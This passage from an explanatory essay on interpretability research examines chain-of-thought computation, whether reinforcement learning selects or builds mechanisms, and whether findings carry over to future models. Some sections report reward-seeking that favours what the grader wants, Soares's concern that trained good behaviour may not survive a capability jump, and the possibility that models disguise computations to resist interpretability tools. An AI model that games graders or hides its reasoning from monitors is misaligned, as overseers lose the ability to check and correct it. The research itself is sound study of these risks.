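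Ariel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forced 29 models to answer directly. Models with higher single-pass accuracy on MATH-500 tended to gain more from chain of thought, by about 1.07 points for each extra point of accuracy. When the models were only asked to keep their answers short, the figure was 0.03, because the stronger models often included reasoning in those answers. Results by model size were less consistent. Larger models gained more in all eight model series on a set of logic and language tasks, but in only four on MATH-500.

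These findings are compatible if more capable models can solve harder problems both in a single pass and with written steps. Suppose a small model can add two numbers in a single pass but needs written steps to add four, while a larger model can add four in a single pass but needs written steps to add eight. The larger model then relies less on written steps for four-number sums but gains more from them on eight-number sums, which the small model gets wrong with or without them. Stronger models can therefore seem to move work into or out of the text, depending on how hard the questions are.

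### Training the steps back into the pass

Researchers can also train a model to do internally what it first did in written steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models to multiply with written steps, then gradually deleted the steps from the training examples until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits.

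*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) examines a model trained by this method to multiply four-digit numbers. The model's attention heads stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieved them to compute later digits of the answer. The model also represented digits with Fourier features. It had therefore moved the calculation out of the text but largely kept the algorithm, which still relied on products of individual digits. The model still wrote its answer one digit at a time, so it could spread the work over several passes.

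Changing how a model reads numbers can have a similar effect. Kreitner and colleagues gave small models an encoding that represents each number, however long, as a single token built from its binary digits. After training on millions of calculations, the models could do basic arithmetic almost perfectly without written steps. Like Deng and colleagues' result, this shows that the poor multiplication scores with reasoning off aren't a fixed limit of transformers. If the two complexity classes differ, neither method could enable a model to track cups through lists of any length in one pass, because a model that answers in one pass is still a circuit of fixed depth.

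### Whether the answer is there before the steps

A model might also compute its answer before it writes any steps, and write them only as a record. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small trained network as a probe to look for the final answer in models' internal states at each point in the chain. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason on 12 kinds of task.

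In one task, the model had to say whether a certain digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. It went through the list in writing and kept a count. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the right answer in the 7-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Point in the chain | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| After the fourth-to-last digit | 0.49 |
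| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 |

Just before the last digit, the model has an almost complete count in its text and the remaining digit in its prompt, so it needs only one short step to reach the answer. The probe still couldn't detect the answer, and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. The probe may have missed it, but both models also did little better than guessing when they had to answer without a written chain of reasoning. These results are good evidence that the models rely on their written steps to do this task.

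On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues used these early predictions to decide when to skip the reasoning. With their stricter setting, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of knowledge questions but on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy across all tasks hardly changed, so the chain was mostly unnecessary on the skipped questions. But even on these tasks, the early predictions were less accurate than the model's own direct answers, so they look more like rough estimates than the results of a finished calculation.

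Mathematics problems fall in between. He, Fan and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024 partway through and made it answer:

| Part of the chain kept | Right answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |

Accuracy rose in step with the share of problems whose answer the model had already written, so the model could rarely give an answer it hadn't yet written. This also explains why shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model only has to find the sentence that contains the answer in its last pass. The order of the sentences may still have mattered while the model was writing them.

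### What each written step takes from a single pass

The shift from single passes to written steps is clearest for exact multiplication, counting problems, tracking rearrangements and competition mathematics. It is weak for addition and for many questions about facts or common sense, where a single pass already achieves most of the accuracy. Work moves back into a single pass on problems that become easy for larger models, and in models that researchers have trained to multiply without writing out the steps.

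Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it still needs at least one forward pass to produce each step. For the small products and sums in a long multiplication, it could use the same heuristic neurons and circular codes that it uses for bare equations. This is plausible because Llama 3 models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and code. But comparing accuracy with reasoning on and off can't confirm it, because a model might use other components when a sum appears partway through a chain of reasoning.

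Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training a model to reason leaves its single-pass abilities largely unchanged. They gave the same single-pass decision training to base models and to versions that had already learned to think before answering. On practical questions, the two 4-billion-parameter models scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and both 9-billion-parameter models scored 90.1%. On logs with several changes, the versions that had learned to think did worse, scoring 50% against 70% at the smaller size and 71% against 76% at the larger. The decision training may have erased some differences, but there was no sign that learning to reason in text had improved the models' single-pass performance.

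Errors can also carry over from the single pass into the written reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge the reliability of sources. With thinking off, the models trusted sources with specious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones. Turning thinking on changed how strongly a source's presentation affected them, but all four still failed to tell the two kinds of numbers apart. If written reasoning had replaced the quick judgment with a different procedure, the models should have caught at least some of these errors. The reasoning seems instead to have built on that judgment.

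## Whether reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms or selects existing ones

Reinforcement learning turns a *base model*, the product of pretraining, into a reasoning model. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the steps in the better solutions more probable and the steps in the worse ones less probable. Over many rounds, the model reaches the right answer more often, usually by writing longer solutions.

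The model has to write a good solution before training can reward that solution. Reinforcement learning might therefore only reweight existing strategies, making some more common. But small changes can accumulate over many rounds, until the model solves problems in ways that the base model practically never would.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it is

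$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model solves more of the test.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Programming and questions about images gave similar results. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

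Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the base model got right, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound. Programs also have to pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing.

Coverage falls partly because the models' answers become less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models in training eventually solved fewer of their training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. Their answers became less varied even on questions they had never solved, so training on some questions had narrowed their answers to others. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains mathematically that this narrowing happens because training gives the largest boost to the correct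 solutions that the base model already writes most often.

These results favor selection, but pass@k alone can't settle the question because it counts right answers regardless of the process that produced them. A model could gain a new mechanism and still lose coverage if it used that mechanism on problems where the old one worked better.

Pass@k also can't show whether a model became more reliable because its old mechanism improved or because another one took over. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the solution on only 0.5% of attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000, so by pass@1000 it can already solve the problem. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds on 61% of attempts, and pass@k is the same whichever mechanism produced the improvement.

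Failure in many attempts also does not prove that a strategy is absent. A strategy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000. Yet, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so the line between "rare" and "absent" depends on how many attempts researchers can run.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were improbable for the base model. Judging by *perplexity*, which reflects the average probability of each token, they were not. However, this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a few improbable but decisive steps. If the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand to each of five tokens in a 1,000-token solution, perplexity is only about 3.5% higher than if those tokens were certain, but the base model would produce all five only once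 in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

*Distillation* trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used each reasoning model's internal states to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, meant to capture behaviors such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that behavior when added to the base model's internal state.

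They then had the base model write solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's state determined which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage this steering recovered. These are the results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
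|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones. In the first group, steering changed the base model's state at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The gains depended on the particular vectors used, since random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

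Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has. But the steered model gets that timing from the reasoning model, which could have learned a new mechanism to supply it. If so, reinforcement learning would have extended the existing mechanisms, not just reweighted them. Steering also recovered less of the gain in larger models. On the two harder sets of problems, it recovered 83% to 107% for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but only 49% to 60% for those with 7 and 32 billion, leaving about half of the larger models' gain unexplained.

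The low recovery for distilled models may mean that distillation installed new mechanisms or, as Venhoff and colleagues accept, that their method didn't find good vectors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking in a distilled Llama model and concluded that training had repurposed existing representations.

### Changes in weights and attention heads

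Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models and seven training algorithms and found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively the same. The changes were spread through nearly all the weight matrices. Runs with different random seeds or training data changed many of the same weights, more than would be expected by chance.

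The part of the weight change that matters for reasoning may be even simpler. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant component of the weight update recovers over 99% of the performance gain. Ward and colleagues, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance by training a similarly restricted update.

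Selection could explain these results, since a small adjustment may be enough to change which strategy a model uses. But the changed weights could also form new circuits, because 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, more than GPT-2 Small has in total. To tell which happened, researchers have to find out what the changed weights do.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after training to find attention heads that appeared only afterward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions added many new heads to its circuits, and most stayed to the end. Reinforcement learning added relatively few, and the set of new heads kept changing as the reward rose and fell. In distilled models, about two-thirds of the original heads remained in the circuits, which the researchers interpret as a sign that training extended the existing circuits.

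Ablation gave mixed evidence on whether the new heads matter. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off several of them lowered accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Switching off heads found only in the base model's circuits lowered it more, to 53.0%. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, removing new heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems.

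The "new" heads also already existed in the base model, and training brought them into the traced circuit. Park and colleagues found that circuit by comparing openings typical of the reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the base model's more formal ones. Some of the new heads may therefore affect how an answer begins more than how the model solves the problem.

### Starting from known strategies

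Researchers can recognize a new strategy more easily when they know which ones the model had at the start. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, created these conditions with Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic modulo 11, using scrambled symbols for the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In *evaluation* problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In *inversion* problems, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

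The researchers taught some copies to work forward through the operations, some to work backward, and some to do either at random. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but working forward suits evaluation and working backward suits inversion. These lessons used problems with two to five operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine, on which accuracy changed as follows:

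| Methods taught | Evaluation, before → after | Inversion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The copy that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to choose the right method for each problem. The backward-only copy became much more reliable at inversion using the method it already had. None of the copies invented a method, and the forward-only copy kept failing at inversion no matter how much reward it could have earned. In this experiment, reinforcement learning reweighted and extended existing methods but did not replace them.

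The difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning also mattered. When they had only two to five operations, the copies with one method got no better at the longer problems. The copy with both methods improved from 47.0% to 60.0% overall, compared with 95.7% after training on the longer problems. More varied training before reinforcement learning may also help in less artificial settings. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports this effect, but its comparisons still need to be repeated with different random seeds.

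Krishnamurthy and colleagues identified methods from what the model wrote, so their experiment can't show whether the internal process behind each step changed. They also used only one small model and at most 1,000 training steps. They cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as a case where continued training on challenging problems does appear to produce new reasoning abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum can also extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. If such models reliably solve problems that their base models fail in thousands of attempts, it is much less plausible that training only selected existing mechanisms.

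Combining old skills is an intermediate case. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested chains of three to five subproblems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance if the model had already practiced two-part chains, but had no effect if it had only practiced the subproblems separately. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Such a model would be running a new algorithm made of old parts, so whether its mechanism counts as new depends on the level of description.

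### How a rare solution becomes the usual one

A model can learn a strategy before that strategy becomes dominant. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a task simple enough to analyze. The model reads 50 values, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, known as their *parity*. Most training examples contain only the answer, but a fraction *q* also include the running product after each value.

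A small transformer quickly learns to continue the running product, but it can't learn to give the answer directly from a practical number of examples. (Unlike tracking the cups, this task does have a single-pass solution, but it is very hard to learn.) When the model samples its answers at random, it writes a long solution with probability *q* and is then right. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

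$$q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}$$

or 62.5% if a quarter of the examples are long.

If the model instead always picks the most probable next token, it does no better than guessing when *q* is small. Every long solution begins by repeating the first value, and half of the short answers are that value too. After writing it, the model can continue, which has weight *q*, or stop, which has weight (1 − *q*)/2, so it continues only if *q* is greater than one-third. The researchers found a threshold near that point in their transformers. With *q* at 25%, the model was still guessing after nearly 13 million examples.

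Reinforcement learning changes this quickly. All the long solutions earn a reward, but only half of the short ones do. If the model then trains on its rewarded answers, the ratio of long to short doubles in each round:

| Round | Long : short | Share of long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 : 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 : 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 32 : 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 3 | 99.7% |

In this idealized calculation, one round is enough to pass the one-third threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance level to 100% almost immediately, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − *q*)/*q*, so even quite rare solutions can become dominant.

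The model had learned to extend the running product before reinforcement learning began, but its usual behavior changed completely during that training. A researcher who studied only the pretrained model's most probable answers would have seen guesses and could have concluded that reinforcement learning built the successful method. Timing also supports the selection account. When reinforcement learning began too early, answers could grow longer without becoming reliable, presumably because the model hadn't yet learned to carry out the steps.

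Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same behavior in GPT-2 models trained on multiplication and in Llama 3 8B models trained on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems. But they themselves added the long solutions to the training data. Their work shows how much selection can achieve when a good solution is already present, but not how often one is present for the problems that reasoning models learn to solve.

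### Why varied training favors general strategies

In the parity task, the long method spreads because it earns more reward. When training covers many kinds of task, or *environments*, it also matters how many of them a strategy works in. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One prediction is that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself by working out what the grader wants.

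A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a general strategy starts 1,000 times weaker than the specialized habit for each environment. Each update strengthens the general strategy by 1% everywhere and the habit for the current environment by 2%. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the habit is about 19 million times stronger than the general strategy. If the same 1,000 updates are split equally across ten environments, each habit gets only 100 of them, and the general strategy ends up about three times as strong as each habit.

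The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The effect depends on how well an update in one environment carries over to others. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, so varied training could spread a useful skill in the same way.

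Selection can therefore replace mechanisms, because if a general strategy displaces ten specialized ones, most tasks get a different mechanism even though training creates no new ones. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens in language models. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of a model from later in reinforcement learning sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. It covered one open model and didn't vary the range of training tasks, so it didn't test the prediction about varied training.

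## Arguments from these findings to future models

Researchers can examine the internals only of existing models, and they have done most of the detailed work on small ones. They have to extrapolate to stronger models, and they disagree about what to expect. Some of the best-known predictions are older than most of the evidence and are based on other arguments.

### Expecting change: Olah and Soares

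Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, expected that as networks get stronger, they would become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Larger models are confusing because, in Olah's view, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. His example was that InceptionV1 is both more powerful and easier to interpret than AlexNet, another image classifier. He expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that are just as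 clear but alien to people. Hubinger thought this last decline in interpretability might only reflect the limits of human readers, and that a reader with AI assistance might still understand the models.

The curve describes how well people can read a network, so it is only indirect evidence about the network's mechanisms. When a muddled concept becomes a clean one, the model may have sharpened a mechanism it already had, which would be extension. A switch to alien concepts would be closer to replacement, but only if the model stopped using the familiar ones. It is also doubtful that larger language models follow the curve. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that *superposition* gets worse in larger models. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and are hard to separate. Venkatesh compared three kinds of circuit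 across six language models and found that the design of the attention layers predicted a circuit's layout more reliably than the number of parameters did.

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a more abrupt change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system will start to work well in fields far outside its training, as humans do and chimpanzees don't. His main reason is that systems can learn the same general lessons about how to think accurately from many different training tasks, so capable systems tend to converge on a common way of working. He mainly worries that the good behavior developers trained into the system earlier will not last through this change.

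In a follow-up post, Soares applies this to tools for reading a network's concepts. He imagines someone scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. They might have decoded the visual cortex and kept up well until primates, then found their tools inadequate for a human thinking about abstract mathematics. Soares also expects many gains to come from outside gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, much as human knowledge accumulated in culture rather than in genes.

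His analogy supports the weaker claim that new abilities are added to old mechanisms rather than replacing them. A person who does topology still sees with much the same visual system, so the earlier scans would still be accurate about vision. Such additions would be enough to defeat a monitor that reads only the old concepts, but they wouldn't make earlier findings false. Gains that don't come from gradient descent may leave the weights unchanged, since a model that writes out its steps can solve harder problems with the same single-pass mechanisms.

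Current findings about circuits can hardly confirm or refute Soares's prediction. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, but he expects to recognize those levels only when he sees them. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future systems will work without supervision.

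### Expecting continuity: universality and convergence

Olah also made the best-known case for continuity. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called *universality*. Hubinger gives the example that many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two to recognize a dog facing either way. In a passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could catalog features in something like a periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

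Trott tested a simple case in 36 Pythia models, nine from different random starts at each of four sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. For each attention head, Trott measured how much of its attention a token gives, on average, to the token just before it. Heads that specialize in this tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in how specialized the best head was during training. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and became more specialized, which looks like a sharper version of the same mechanism. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

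Huh and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when their designs, tasks and kinds of data differ, because text and images reflect the same world. Huh and colleagues argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find a good one.

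Some of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the items, which leaves only chance matches. If two models score 0.40 for similarity but shuffled versions typically score 0.35, most of the 0.40 could be due to chance. After the correction, most of the convergence found by measures of overall structure disappeared.

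Agreement about near neighbors survived. For example, two models might both place "viola" and "cello" closest to "violin" but disagree about how close each one is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures that survived differ from those that didn't in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models doesn't establish a single underlying reality, since models could also agree because of spurious correlations. It allows the weaker claim that models converge on a shared statistical account of their data, which is enough for an argument about future models.

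### Expecting a mixture: Beckmann and Queloz

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, because neither its design nor its training objective does much to limit how many it develops. A model therefore accumulates several mechanisms for the same task, from memorized answers to general rules, and runs them at the same time. For example, when Claude 3.5 names the sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely answers, while the name separately makes basketball more likely.

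Their most detailed example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It keeps an internal record of the board. When researchers changed the record of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. But the model also uses cruder rules. For example, some neurons track how late in the game it is and favor moves common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because shortcuts take less computation when few squares are left.

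Beckmann and Queloz also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the specialized weights suppressed recitation of memorized text and recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact.

If this view is right, a stronger model would gain better mechanisms while keeping its cruder ones, and some of its improvement would come from changing how much it relies on each. However, finding two mechanisms together at one moment doesn't show that both will last. The modular addition network also had two halfway through training, and it later lost one of them.

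### Testing the argument for change

The case for expecting change from the experimental findings can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the cases researchers have studied, gains in capability came with new mechanisms.
2. Future gains will resemble those cases.
3. So future gains will bring new mechanisms.

Gains came with new mechanisms in only some of the studied cases, and whether they did depends on how the model improved. The clearest replacements, in modular addition and picture labeling, happened when researchers trained one small network for longer. Longer training mostly extended Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic heuristics, at least after the first sixth of the run. The evidence on larger models is mixed. Qwen-3 models with 4 billion parameters or more had planning features that smaller ones barely had, while Llama 3 models of different sizes do arithmetic with the same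 kinds of neurons. A finding about longer training therefore can't be assumed to apply to larger models.

The studied cases are also not a random sample. Grokking attracted researchers because the change was dramatic, so replacements are probably overrepresented in the literature. Equally accurate networks can use different algorithms, so some differences between weak and strong models are unrelated to capability.

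The resemblance to future gains is even weaker. Language models rarely train on the same example as often as the modular addition network did, so for many tasks they never have a complete table of memorized answers to replace. The resemblance is stronger for material that recurs often, such as small sums and well-known facts.

Modular addition is also unusual because it has a perfect solution. Once the network has learned a general algorithm that is always right, a new one can't improve its accuracy. Under the theory of circuit efficiency, only a more efficient circuit would then replace it, unless the training data changed. The fact that a network replaced a memorized table with a rule is therefore poor evidence that it will later replace the rule.

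A better algorithm could still replace language models' imperfect heuristics, but the benefit may be tiny. Suppose that three-digit additions make up one in 100,000 tokens of training text and that a model gets 97% of them right. A perfect algorithm could then correct at most 3 predictions in 10 million. Long sums leave more room for improvement, but a model that can add column by column in writing doesn't need a new single-pass mechanism for them. The argument for replacement is therefore strongest for common tasks that models still often get wrong and that written steps don't solve.

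### Testing the argument for continuity

The opposing argument has the same form:

1. Separately trained models, both weak and strong, have developed similar mechanisms for the same tasks.
2. They did so because their tasks and data favor those mechanisms, and future models will have similar tasks and data.
3. So future models will have similar mechanisms.

There is good evidence that different models have similar attention heads, number codes and steps in the indirect-object circuit, but much of it comes from tasks that small models already do well. Models in the same family are also less independent than they look, because they often share training text or, like the smallest Llama 3 models, derive from a larger one. Researchers often start from a mechanism they know and look for it in another model. This can confirm that the old mechanism is still there, but it can easily miss a second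 one beside it.

Data plausibly favor some mechanisms. Decimal notation, for instance, would explain why so many language models represent numbers with a period of ten. But the Clock and the Pizza show that the same task and data can allow more than one solution. Future models may also be trained on different tasks and data, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of the prediction of existing text. Developers also change the architecture, which mattered more than size in Venkatesh's comparison.

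The convergence hypothesis supports the inference that today's mechanisms will last only if today's models are already close to the point of convergence, and the studies of similarity don't establish that. If strong models resemble one another more than weak models do, at least some weak models must differ from the strong ones, so convergence implies that representations change as models improve and stabilize later.

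Models with similar representations may still use different algorithms. Barez and colleagues find more evidence that algorithms recur across models than that representations converge. They argue that if only the algorithms recur, detailed findings may hold only for a particular model family or task, and even a complete account of one model may not apply to others.

### Steel's account of extrapolation

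Biologists have a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when such an inference is justified. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind. Steel rejects the simplest policy, which is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. His objection is that this makes extrapolation easiest where researchers know least.

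A better policy would be to check that the animal and the human share the relevant mechanism, but researchers who already fully knew the human mechanism wouldn't need the animal. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. He proposes avoiding it with *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers compare only the stages where the two systems are likely to differ in important ways.

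His main example concerns aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but did not do so in experiments on mice. A trial in humans would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the toxin:

| | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of metabolism | Similar, but faster | Similar | Similar |
| Second phase | Detoxifies very effectively | Does not | Does not |
| Cancer from aflatoxins | Not found | Found | To be inferred |

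Humans resembled rats at the stage that protects mice, so the rat was the better model. The researchers didn't need to follow the whole process in humans.

The same approach could work for addition. A stronger model is likely to differ in how it splits numbers into tokens, lines up the columns and handles carries, and in whether it writes out the steps. Researchers could check those stages first and put less effort into the number codes, which vary less between models. Steel also allows them to compare only a later stage if any important difference at an earlier one would have to show up there. Comparing final answers would miss the difference between the Clock and the Pizza, since both answer correctly, but comparing their scores for the possible answers would show it.

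But choosing the right stages takes some knowledge of the target. Toxicologists knew that metabolism often determines whether a substance causes cancer, and they had human cells to test. For a future model, researchers have only its planned design and their experience with earlier models until its first checkpoints are available. Steel's method is therefore better suited to extending a finding from an open model to an existing commercial one, if the commercial model's developer allows access.

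Even a successful comparison may establish less than interpretability researchers want. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that Steel's method supports the conclusion that a cause has an effect in the target, but doesn't identify the mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. For example, researchers might correctly infer that damaging a stronger model's number codes would make it worse at addition, without knowing how it combines the numbers.

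Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system itself. In one Malaysian village, an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first most people were better off. But the second crop required faster harvests, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring workers, and poorer villagers lost wages. A prediction based on an accurate description of the old economy would have been wrong. Further training can likewise change the mechanism a prediction depends on, particularly when it rewards a new kind of behavior.

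### What interpretability researchers said in 2026

Comparing even a few stages takes a lot of computation in the largest models. Barez and colleagues report that training interpretable substitutes for the MLP layers of a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider this intractable for frontier models. Methods that need less computation, such as probes, scale better but give only a coarse picture. *Not All Attention Is Equal* predicts three obstacles above about 70 billion parameters: superposition, many more ways for parts in different layers to combine, and outputs that may each depend on so many attention heads that researchers can't attribute them to any one head.

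Barez and colleagues also warn that interpretability tools can fail without any visible sign when the inputs change. They recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers who examined only the parts with the top 10% of scores can justifiably say that they found no deception circuit among those parts, but not that none exists. Barez and colleagues add that mechanisms may change for a reason that has little to do with doing a task better. If developers use interpretability tools or publish how the tools work, capable models may learn to spread out or disguise their computations in ways that resist them. They raise this as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed.

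Automation could make extrapolation less important, because researchers could analyze each new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of the results. The tools also need to improve. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations, and they did no better with tools for reading the model's internal states than with transcripts alone.
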